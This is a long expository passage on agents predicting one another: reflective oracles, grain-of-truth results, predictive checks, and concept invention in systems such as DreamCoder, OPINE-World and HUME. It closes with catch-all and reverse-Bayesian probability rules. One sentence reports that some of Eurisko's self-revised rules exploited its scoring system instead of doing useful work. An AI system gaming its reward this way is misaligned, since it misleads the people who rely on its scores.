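Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the result that Nachbar developed in papers of 1997 and 2005. It applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does worse by committing openly to an action than by responding to the opponent's. In such games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

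- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another policy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every policy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

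Matching pennies shows how these conditions conflict, at least for players who care only about the current round. If A has a nearly best response, then by purity the class contains a deterministic policy that only makes moves this response plays with at least the minimum probability. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for B that beats the deterministic one in every round. If these two policies play each other, A can learn to predict B from the moves. From then on, a nearly best response would hardly ever show the losing side. But the deterministic policy keeps showing the losing side, so A's response must keep giving that side at least the minimum probability and therefore can't be nearly best.

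Foster and Young make no assumption about how the players learn, so their result covers players who are not Bayesian. They start from a two-player zero-sum game like matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. They then add a random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff before play begins. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's, learns only from past actions, and maximises its expected discounted reward, whatever the discount rate. If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

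The argument is short for players who care only about the current round. Suppose that B's observations lead it to give A's heads a probability of 0.127. A rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. If $u(a,b)$ is B's payoff when A shows $a$ and B shows $b$, this requires

$$0.127\,u(H,H) + 0.873\,u(T,H) = 0.127\,u(H,T) + 0.873\,u(T,T).$$

Only finitely many histories can lead up to a given round, so B can make only finitely many predictions. Payoffs from a continuous range have zero chance of exactly satisfying any of the resulting equations, so each player shows a definite side in every round. They cannot both be predicting well, because A would then match B's side while B avoided A's.

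Foster and Young rule out the possibility that patient players instead settle into complicated patterns that involve no chance. They show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to win more than a tiny amount. A player who became predictable would let the other win more than that, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties. The abstract of the published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* describes forecasts that are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", so the errors are more than occasional.

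### Questions that a program can ask about itself

One program can predict another by running it, but if both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither finishes. Theorists often get around limits on computation by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program could settle. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program ever finishes. But as MIRI explains, a halting oracle cannot predict a program that has a halting oracle of its own, because that program could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

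In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each query contains a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. The program may flip coins and may itself query the oracle. The question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The rules in Leike and colleagues are:

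- If $T$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, the answer must be yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with a probability greater than $1-p$, the answer must be no.
- In all other cases the oracle may answer yes, answer no, or choose at random.

Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, and any answer is allowed in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version with a single cutoff in this range, say 0.4. The oracle answers yes below the cutoff and no above it, and may answer randomly only at the cutoff itself. In effect, it treats $T$ as a program that always finishes and outputs 1 with probability 0.4. Another program can find the cutoff without running $T$ by asking about a threshold of one half, then one quarter or three quarters depending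 on the answer, and so on.

If $T$ always finishes, the gap shrinks to a single point, and the oracle may randomise only when the threshold equals the true probability. This limited randomisation is enough to avoid contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

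If $1-r$ were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so $r$ would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If $1-r$ were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $1-r = 1/2$. The threshold then equals the true probability, so the oracle may randomise, and it answers yes half the time. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

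In matching pennies, the same reasoning produces the equilibrium. Suppose A asks the oracle whether B shows heads with a probability above one half, and shows heads if so. B asks the same about A, and shows tails if so. If B were more likely to show heads, A would certainly show heads, and B would then certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. Every other imbalance leads to a similar contradiction, so both players show heads exactly half the time. All the randomness comes from the oracle, not from instructions in the players' programs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that an oracle's answers can be consistent for every program at once, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind that John Nash used to show that games have equilibria.

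### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with the class of everything a randomized program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. Where a program might never finish, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability. The class contains all computable policies and a Bayesian mixture over the whole class.

To see that best responses belong to the class too, suppose an agent has two actions with expected values of 0.7 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program can use these values to output 1 with probability

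$$\frac{0.7 - 0.6 + 1}{2} = 0.55.$$

The agent queries the oracle on whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. If the first action is better, the answer must be yes, and the agent takes that action. If the second action is better, the answer must be no. If the two actions have exactly equal value, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is a best response. An ordinary program could not do this reliably, because it can only approximate the values and may never establish that they are tied.

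The copying program that ruled out the class of computable policies causes no such problem here. It can still run B's program, but when B is indifferent, the oracle draws its random answers to the two programs independently, so the copying program matches B only some of the time.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that the class also escapes both impossibility results. It fails Nachbar's purity condition because a contrary policy can go through a list of all programs and, in round $t$, do the opposite of what program $t$ would do. Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere on the list, and in that round it takes an action to which the contrary policy gives no probability. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, since it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range. In the new setting there are only countably many possibilities, each with a positive prior probability,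 and the oracle's choices about programs that never finish can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

This last way around Foster and Young's result restricts payoffs to a countable set, which gives up little because a digital system's payoffs already come from one. But it also relies on exact ties, which depend on an idealised oracle that adjusts the values. An agent with only approximate values cannot count on those ties, so the result is still a good reason to doubt that ordinary learners will come to predict each other in games like matching pennies.

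### Convergence when the game is known, and when it is not

Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to their class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, found that it had not fully stated or proved this, and supplied the proof. They construct a policy in the class whose probabilities are always at least a fixed fraction of any other member's. Each player uses this policy as its model of every opponent and chooses a best response. In any computable game that the players know and repeat forever, play then comes close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian, although Leike and colleagues had said this knowledge was necessary.

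A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies and the "hell" hypotheses that Leike and Hutter had used against AIXI. Suppose A repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while B always shows heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds. B could win every round by showing the opposite of A's next side, but B believes that showing tails would probably mean zero reward forever, and A has a similar belief about leaving its sequence. Neither player tests its belief, even though both give the truth a positive probability.

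Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agent explore. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. It does this until the rewards still to come count for only a small share of the total that remained when it drew the hypothesis, and then draws again. Eventually B draws a hypothesis without a hell and tries tails. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use Thompson sampling over the class, then in any computable multi-agent environment the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1. The agents need not know the rules or even that other agents exist.

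The guarantee does not rule out permanent mistakes, because it compares an agent's expected reward with the best the agent could still achieve from its present situation. A robot that breaks itself beyond repair while exploring a stairwell satisfies this standard, because no policy could do better once the robot is broken. The agents also generally do not learn how others would react in situations that have not arisen, so they may respond badly if one does.

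All of this requires a reflective oracle, which nobody can build exactly. But Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right answers, as with Solomonoff's mixture. The program assigns rough answers to the first few queries, runs the programs in those queries for a limited number of steps, and checks the answers for contradictions. It then adds another query and allows finer answers. If it cannot continue consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to agents with more than two actions.

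### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the class to an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. AIXI chooses an action by planning every later action in advance. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its later actions using a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy, which it keeps alongside its hypotheses about the environment. It then picks the current action with the highest expected reward given that prediction. Practical systems do something similar when they train a network to imitate the results of a compute-intensive search, so that the next search can be narrower.

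Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself contain a grain of truth only if its own policy is among the policies it considers. The 2023 proposal assumed this without constructing a suitable class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective-oracle class is suitable. An agent using this class can represent itself in its own hypothesis space, which AIXI cannot do. They leave open whether Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to that of an agent that plans, because the existing argument needs a further technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any class.

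### One oracle for everyone

The main objection to these results is that many reflective oracles exist and every agent has to use the same one. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Each queries its oracle to predict what the other will do and responds accordingly. One reflective oracle can consistently answer that both keep left, and another that both keep right. If the robots use these two oracles, one each, then one keeps left, the other keeps right, and they collide. They might learn to avoid each other over many meetings, but the convergence theorems no longer guarantee it, because a policy computed with one oracle may not belong to the class that another oracle defines.

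Choosing an oracle amounts to choosing an equilibrium in advance for every possible game. Real agents would have to agree on which equilibrium to play, through convention or negotiation, and the theory doesn't explain how they would do so. They would also need approximations that run in limited time, and these are likely to differ between agents.

Wyeth and colleagues concede that the shared oracle is hard to justify in general, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent predicting itself can reasonably use a single oracle. Sharing also matters less when the other agents are ordinary programs, because every reflective oracle's class includes all computable policies. The problem would shrink further if someone found a natural family of oracles that can approximate one another's answers, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

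Another objection is that the method is too narrow. Other agents are only one example of something too complicated for an agent to simulate. A robot cannot simulate the weather or the crowd in a lobby either, and a reflective oracle seems to offer little help with those. One might expect a good theory of reasoning about complicated environments to cover other agents as a special case. A defender can reply that other agents need special treatment because, unlike the weather, they can change their behavior in response to a forecast. This is a reasonable reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that reflective oracles solve only the part of the problem that comes from agents predicting each other.

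Another approach is to allow hypotheses that make only partial predictions. A robot too small to simulate another robot like itself may still discover that the other robot never enters a room while the door is closing. A hypothesis could cover only that regularity and assign no probabilities to anything else. It could then be true even if the hypothesis space contains no complete description of the other robot. However, the agent can no longer simply maximise expected reward, because it lacks probabilities for some outcomes. Proposals of this kind also need their own proofs that agents learn to act well.

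Reflective oracles show that the grain of truth problem is not inherently contradictory, since a large class of policies can contain the best responses of agents who reason about that same class. But this works because the class contains every computable policy from the start. Its agents can begin without knowing that other agents exist, because their hypotheses already include programs that contain other agents. A real robot has far fewer hypotheses. If its ontology treats other robots as objects that sometimes move, it has to notice that these objects react to what it does, and then form the concept of another agent, before any of these theorems could help it.

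## Detecting that a concept is missing and inventing a new one

A learner can't tell from Bayes' rule alone that it is missing a concept. The rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so one can come out far more probable than the rest even when all of them are bad. To detect this, the learner has to compare its predictions directly with the data, which statisticians call a predictive check.

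### Predictive checks

Suppose a learner watches 100 coin flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails, but all its hypotheses treat the flips as independent and differ only in the probability of heads. If it starts with a uniform prior, its best estimate after 50 heads and 50 tails is exactly one half, and it is 95% sure that the true value lies between about 0.40 and 0.60. The estimate looks excellent, and the learner's surprise doesn't reveal the alternating pattern either. Its hypotheses make every ordering of 50 heads and 50 tails equally probable, so its total surprise is about 103 bits whether the flips alternate or come in random order.

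A predictive check takes a statistic, works out which values the model would produce, and compares them with the actual value. A useful statistic here is the number of switches, meaning flips that differ from the one before. There are 99 chances to switch. Independent flips of a fair coin produce 49.5 switches on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{99 \times 0.25}$, about 4.97. The data contain 99 switches, and

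$$\frac{99 - 49.5}{4.97} \approx 10,$$

so the result lies about ten standard deviations above the expected number. The model is clearly wrong, and the failed check hints at a repair, which is a hypothesis in which each flip depends on the last.

A check finds only failures that affect the statistic someone chose to examine. Counting heads would have found nothing wrong with this model. Counting switches also fails if the flips come in pairs (two heads, two tails, two heads and so on). That sequence is as regular as the first, but it has 49 switches, almost exactly the expected number. Comparing each flip with the one two places earlier would expose the pattern, since all 98 pairs differ and the model expects only 49 to differ.

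Running a thousand checks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, will produce one false alarm on average even when the model is right. Some patterns would still escape every check, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, even though a short program can produce it. Detecting a gap also takes some of the same imagination as filling it, because anyone who counts switches between heads and tails already suspects that the order of the flips matters.

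### Noise, a bad assumption or a missing concept

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not what. When the delivery robot leaves the small room after a single ride and sees corridor B instead of A, three explanations fit. The camera image may have been misread. One of the robot's auxiliary assumptions (things it took for granted in deriving the prediction) may be false. For example, its wheel counts may be off, so that it entered a different small room than it thought. Or the building may contain a kind of room that moves.

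More rides of the same kind may not help, because a high enough estimate of camera error fits any number of them, as the robot's first encounter with the lift showed. Taking two pictures in a row on each trip can help. If the camera were wrong half the time at random, the two pictures would disagree on about half of all trips, and the chance of their agreeing on ten trips running would be only 1 in 1,024. A smear on the lens could still distort both pictures in the same way, so the robot might also read the number on a nearby door. A chalk mark on the wall of the small room would show whether the robot had entered the same room each time. Passing these tests makes a missing concept more likely, but they rule out only the rival explanations that someone thought to test.

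### Detecting novelty in open worlds

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes that a system's designers did not anticipate and its training data do not cover. The system has to detect the change and adapt with little time and experience. The paper's main example is SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents and six teams built tests for them, in settings that included Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition. The programme kept the agents' designers from learning which changes were coming so that they could not prepare their agents for specific tests.

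In each trial, the agent first met normal instances of the task, then the testers introduced a change without telling it. A detection counted as correct only if the agent raised no alarm before the change. The testers also measured how many instances the agent went through before a correct detection, and how well it performed afterwards compared with a conventional agent.

The programme sorted novelties into eight types, and its chess examples show that not every novelty requires a new concept. If rooks and bishops swap their starting positions, the old vocabulary still describes the board. But if all pieces move forward one square every three turns, a player whose ontology contains only moves by the two sides needs a new kind of event.

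One finding was that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents coped because their methods never relied on the details that had changed. Identifying the type of novelty did not significantly improve adaptation either. These results are encouraging for performance but less so for safety, because an agent that doesn't notice a change has no reason to slow down or ask for help when it handles the change badly.

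### Building concepts from old ones

Early work on inventing concepts used logic. Suppose a program receives facts about who is whose mother or father, together with examples of grandparents, and must find rules that define "grandparent". With only the given relations, it needs four rules, for the mother's mother, the mother's father and so on. In predicate invention, the program may introduce a relation of its own. Here it can introduce the relation a person would call "parent", with one rule for mothers and another for fathers. A third rule, which applies the new relation twice, then defines "grandparent".

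For grandparents alone, the invention saves one rule, since it replaces four rules with three. If the program also has to define great-grandparents, it needs four rules in total instead of twelve. Cao and Yang make this kind of saving one of their two conditions for a useful new concept, alongside the condition about the search budget. Let $L(\pi)$ be the length of the definition of a new concept $\pi$. For each task $f$ in a family $F$, let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution that the system can find without the concept, and $L'(f)$ the length with it. The concept pays for itself if

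$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f).$$

The sum over a family of tasks matters because almost any label can shorten the description of a single case.

Library learning applies the same idea to programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with a set of programming tasks and some basic functions. It solves the tasks it can, then turns fragments that recur in its solutions into named functions. Later solutions can be shorter and easier to find because they can use these functions. DreamCoder also uses the new functions to update the models that guide its search. A later system, Stitch, extracts such fragments from large collections of programs.

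Two older systems show what can go wrong. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician searched for interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. As Cao and Yang recount, Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the way he had encoded the concepts, since random changes to those programs often produced meaningful mathematics. His next system, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules for choosing what to pursue. Some of those rules exploited the scoring system instead of doing useful work.

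More recent systems use a language model to write the world model as a program, whose predictions they can compare with everything they have seen so far. WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024) uses this method to learn how actions change the world and which results bring a reward. But someone must supply the objects and symbols it uses to write the rules.

### How OPINE-World looks for missing distinctions

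*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends this method to worlds where nobody supplies the symbols. The paper tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, with no explanation of the rules, the actions or the goal. Later levels may add new objects and rules.

OPINE-World keeps three records of each game. Notes in ordinary language hold guesses and open questions, such as whether an object's colour affects how it behaves. A Python program identifies objects on the screen, predicts the effects of actions and plans ahead. A table records how often each effect followed each combination of object type, action and context.

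The table is how the system detects missing distinctions. Suppose the player's piece moved right on six of ten attempts and stayed put on the other four. The games contain no chance, so identical situations must have identical results, and a mixed record suggests that the description lumps different situations together. The system measures the mixture by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means that all effects are equally likely. It adds one imaginary observation of each effect, so that a few consistent results do not count as certainty. If moving and staying put are the only effects on record, the entropy of this group is

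$$-\tfrac{7}{12}\log_2\tfrac{7}{12} - \tfrac{5}{12}\log_2\tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.98.$$

The system gives the groups with the highest total unexplained entropy to the language model that writes the program, along with some simple candidate features such as the types of neighbouring objects. The language model may propose a new property, such as whether a wall stands to the right of the piece, which the system then tests on past data. Here the six successful moves all had open space on the right and the four failures all had a wall, so splitting the group reduces the average entropy to about 0.59. The system keeps a split if it lowers entropy by at least 0.05 and at least one subgroup has three or more observations, at least 95% of which show the same effect.

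That test is lenient. With these ten attempts, a meaningless property that happened to hold for three of them would pass one time in five. The finished program must later pass a stricter test by reproducing every observation so far. Even so, Courtis and colleagues warn that the entropy does not show why a record is mixed. The system may have overlooked a relevant property or grouped two kinds of object under one type. It may also have matched the wrong objects from one frame to the next, or the result may depend on something hidden. A new property may not fix either of the last two problems.

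The table also guides exploration by directing the system towards combinations of object and action that have mixed results or few trials, and away from those that an accepted property now explains. When the program fits all past observations, the system can instead follow a plan that should earn a reward. The system can also learn from a failed plan. In one game, it predicted that filling three cups would complete the level. It filled all three and got no reward, so it recorded that full cups were not the goal.

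### What the ablations found

On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4% and that of GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 84.3%. It completed 20 games with Opus 4.8 and 21 with GPT-5.5. The score uses the squared ratio of a human's action count to the system's, so a level that takes twice as many actions as a human needed earns a quarter of the credit. The best system it was compared with scored 63.7%, also with GPT-5.5.

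In an ablation to measure what the statistical table contributes, removing it lowered the Opus version's score from 78.4% to 58.2% and the number of games it completed from 20 to 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. The full system could model 99.9% of what it had observed and the reduced one 96.4%, so the reduced version did worse mainly because it never saw the evidence. In one game, its notes show that it kept rearranging the same familiar pieces without testing an interaction it needed.

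Random exploration worked less well than the table. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66%, the version without the table scored 53%, and a version that sometimes headed for a random object instead of using the table scored 39%.

The written notes also seem to matter, though the evidence is weaker. With one run per game on five games, the average score was 56% for the full system, 38% with only comments in the code, and 17% with no notes at all. Most of the gain came from two games, and in one game the version with only comments did better than the full system. Courtis and colleagues suggest that the notes help because they record rejected explanations and the reasons for rejecting them, which the program alone does not.

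OPINE-World relies heavily on its environment having no randomness. In a real lobby, the robot's route might be clear on some days and blocked on others for no reason it could discover, and a system that treated every mixed result as a sign of a missing concept would keep looking for one. Even in the games, the full system sometimes used actions on uncertainties unrelated to the goal. A model that fits past observations may still be wrong about situations the system has not visited. The method is also expensive, with the GPT-5.5 run costing about $17,300.

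Newer models have also done well on ARC-AGI-3 without OPINE-World. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of games, at a cost of $26,000. The model used ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets it keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter from its provider, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results the organisers released on 4 December. The winner of the separate competition, whose entries must run offline, scored 72.56%.

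OPINE-World's results come from the public games, so they are not directly comparable with these. But a system evidently does not need OPINE-World's particular table to do well on the benchmark. The ablations are still useful because they show what directed exploration adds when the underlying model stays the same. The method also produces a program that people can read to see which distinctions the system has added, something a high score alone does not reveal.

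### A robot that tests its guesses

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to household robots, where mistakes during exploration matter more than in games. Its system, HUME, starts with a map of the furniture and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. Given an instruction such as "deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table", a language model compares the goal with the robot's current information and proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps. A hypothesis may concern where an object is, what properties it has or what an action does.

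Most hypotheses come with a condition for testing them. For instance, the robot has to be holding a drink to check whether it is sugar-free. A conventional planner then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and includes the tests. It penalizes actions on an object with an untested hypothesis ten times as heavily as normal, so the robot tends to test first. The planner assumes that each test will succeed. If one fails, the language model proposes an alternative and the planner starts again.

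In one trial, the robot guessed the drink was in the refrigerator, took out a can, inspected it and found it was the ordinary kind. It then found the right can on the kitchen island. In another demonstration, a humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It guessed a button added 10 seconds, saw the display rise by 5 seconds, and corrected its model.

Xiao and colleagues tested a conventional planner and a language model planner, each with no hypotheses, hypotheses treated as facts, or hypotheses treated as uncertain. In one simulation, machines heat, wet or clean blocks, and half the machines have no labels. Planners without hypotheses consistently failed there. Treating hypotheses as uncertain gave higher success rates and more efficient routes than treating them as facts, and tests in simulated houses and on a real robot showed the same trend. The robot attempted five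 tasks, three times each. The researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and sometimes reset the scene by hand, so these trials measure planning, not the reliability of the whole robot.

On long block-world tasks, HUME had to replan about 38.5% less often than methods using only a language model, though each round took slightly longer (about 7.9 seconds versus 7.0). Xiao and colleagues attribute the reduction to fewer inconsistent plans and broken constraints, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand. The result is therefore better evidence for combining a language model with a conventional planner than for the robot's ability to invent concepts.

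HUME requires the instruction to contain any missing concept. The robot can discover which drink is sugar-free because someone has told it that being sugar-free matters. It could not infer from repeated failures that it needed a distinction nobody had mentioned. HUME's optimism can also be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that tests a hypothesis by going through an unknown door and then cannot open it from the other side.

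### New concepts, or new combinations of old ones?

Cao and Yang argue that current systems face two gaps on the way to open-ended discovery. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts instead of recombining those that people supply. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept's value before any test can measure it. Sometimes the right test exists but is slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the harder case, the tasks that would show the concept's value cannot be stated until the concept exists. The value of entropy, for example, became clear through later theories and technologies.

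Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels. Systems on the lowest level answer questions directly, and those on the second use a fixed test to improve their answers. Systems on the third level can add to their vocabulary, although people still supply the tasks and tests. A system on the top level would also decide which problems to pursue and revise its own standards. Cao and Yang put DreamCoder on the third level and find no current system that clearly reaches the top.

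By this standard, HUME adds facts and adds effects to its existing actions, but its vocabulary comes from its designers and its instructions. WorldCoder writes new rules using symbols it is given. DreamCoder and OPINE-World go further, since each can create a reusable unit that nobody supplied as a unit and keep it because it helps. One such unit in OPINE-World is the property of having a wall on the right, which would put OPINE-World on the third level.

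Strictly speaking, though, this property is still a combination of old parts, because the system defines it from the positions of the piece and the walls. DreamCoder's functions are combinations too, as is any definition in a general-purpose programming language. This is the old dispute about whether invention is only search. It seems more useful to ask whether the system found the combination without anyone pointing to it, and whether the combination made further problems easier to solve. DreamCoder and OPINE-World both meet these two criteria within their own domains.

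A stronger objection is that a concept can be new to OPINE-World's model of a game but not to the language model that proposes it, which was trained on a great deal of human text about walls, keys, switches and conveyor belts. Lenat's Automated Mathematician had a similar problem, because much of its apparent creativity came from the encoding. Cao and Yang imagine a model with no concept of number that is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, and ask whether it would invent the concept. Ordinary language models cannot be tested this way because they have already learned about numbers, which is one reason to train models only on text from before a chosen date.

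The evidence on the verifier gap is more mixed. OPINE-World is given its standards, which require its program to reproduce past observations and predict the game's reward. Yet these standards still apply when its ontology changes, because the coloured cells on the screen stay the same however the system divides them into objects. This suggests that a system can judge many new concepts without a new kind of test, as long as they improve predictions of something it could already observe. Cao and Yang themselves propose compression and better predictions as provisional measures of a concept's value.

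Prediction is an incomplete test of a new concept. It would not show the value of a mathematical definition that becomes useful only decades later, and a model can predict well while being wrong about something that matters, as the robot was about its camera. Evidence can also take a long time to arrive, and until it does, the system has to decide how far to trust the new concept. OPINE-World either accepts or rejects a proposed distinction. HUME marks each untested hypothesis as "unknown" because, as Xiao and colleagues explain, the models that propose hypotheses do not yet produce reliable probabilities for them.

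## Assigning probability to hypotheses nobody had thought of

A learner with a new hypothesis has to decide how much probability to give it and which old hypotheses should lose some. Bayes' rule cannot answer either question, because it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Most proposed rules concern how the old hypotheses' probabilities change. The new hypothesis's probability is harder to set, and people can estimate it only in special cases.

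### Holding some probability back

A learner can prepare for new ideas by reserving some probability for the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the theories formulated so far is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this in 1970 as a way for scientists to stay open-minded. When someone formulates a new theory, the learner takes its probability from the catch-all and leaves the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. In 1992, the philosopher John Earman compared the catch-all to a well that supplies new theories with their initial probabilities.

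The trouble starts when evidence arrives. If the named theories are $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and the catch-all has prior $\tau$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h_i \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(e \mid h_j)\,P(h_j) + \tau x},$$

where $x$ is the probability of the evidence if none of the named theories is true. Nobody can calculate $x$, since that would require knowing what the unformulated theories predict. It sits in the denominator, so it affects the probability of every named theory as well.

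A small $\tau$ limits the damage for a single likely event, but not for a long series of observations. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips has probability about $10^{-30}$, while some unstated theory gives the actual sequence probability 1. Even if the catch-all starts with probability 0.04, it could end up anywhere between zero and almost one.

Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical probability. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports other worries from Earman. Each new theory takes its probability from what earlier theories left in the catch-all, so later theories get smaller and smaller probabilities. Earman also thought that this process poorly described scientific revolutions, which bring in radically new theories. And if scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs, as the philosopher Kyle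 Stanford argues, the catch-all should start with a fairly high probability.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a learner can make sense of a catch-all, because it is whatever remains of the set of all possibilities after removing the named ones, and the learner has no access to that set. They accept, though, that someone can have a degree of belief in "something else" without being able to say what it is, but deny that rationality requires this. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new ideas without changes.

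### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule that works with or without a catch-all. Let $P$ be the learner's probabilities before the discovery and $P^+$ its probabilities afterwards. For any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$ with positive probability,

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The name "reverse Bayesianism" comes from a comparison with ordinary Bayesian updating, which scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities when evidence rules something out. A reverse Bayesian scales down the probabilities of the old possibilities by a common factor when a discovery adds a new one.

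Karni and Vierø derive the formula from assumptions about how a person chooses between bets. The main assumption is that discovering a new possible outcome does not change the person's preference between two bets that differ only in the old situations. Someone who would rather bet on $A$ than on $B$ for the same prize still would after learning that $C$ could happen.

The formula doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, because it doesn't determine a learner's first prior. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a robot still needs a specific probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) later added beliefs that a person can hold in advance about the chance of discovering an unknown outcome.

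### Two robots make room for a lift

Suppose two delivery robots have each had one strange ride in the small room. Both are considering theory A, that the camera misread the corridor, and theory B, that the wheel counts are off. The "open" robot assigns probability 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to the catch-all. The "closed" robot has no catch-all and assigns two thirds to A and one third to B. An engineer then suggests theory C, that the room moves.

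The open robot moves 0.06 from the catch-all to C and leaves A and B unchanged. The closed robot has to lower A and B to make room for C. The ratio rule requires it to scale both by the same factor, but allows C any probability below 1. If it gives C 0.0625, A falls to 0.625 and B to 0.3125.

On the next ride, both robots' motion sensors register an upward push. Let the probability of that be 0.05 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.9 under C. For the closed robot,

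$$P^+(C \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0625}{0.05 \times 0.625 + 0.1 \times 0.3125 + 0.9 \times 0.0625} \approx 0.47.$$

The open robot gets $0.054/(0.114 + 0.04x)$, where $x$ is the probability of the push if all three theories were false. The result is between 0.35 and 0.47.

| | Open robot, with C added | Open robot, after the push | Closed robot, with C added | Closed robot, after the push |
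|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: camera error | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.625 | 0.26 |
| B: wheel error | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.3125 | 0.26 |
| C: moving room | 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.47 | 0.0625 | 0.47 |
| Catch-all | 0.04 | 0 to 0.26 | none | none |

The robots assign the same odds between any two named theories, before and after the push. After it, both give C 1.8 times the probability of A. The odds match exactly because the closed robot started C at 0.0625, which is C's share of the 0.96 that the open robot gives to named theories. If the closed robot had started C at one half, it would still have followed the ratio rule but would have given over 90% probability to the room moving.

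The catch-all therefore doesn't affect how A, B and C compare with one another. It limits the probability a new theory can start with, and it keeps a positive probability on all three being wrong. Evidence that the named theories predicted badly can also raise the catch-all's probability, which bears on Earman's worry that it will run out. Here it could rise from 0.04 to as much as 0.26, but the robot cannot tell by how much.

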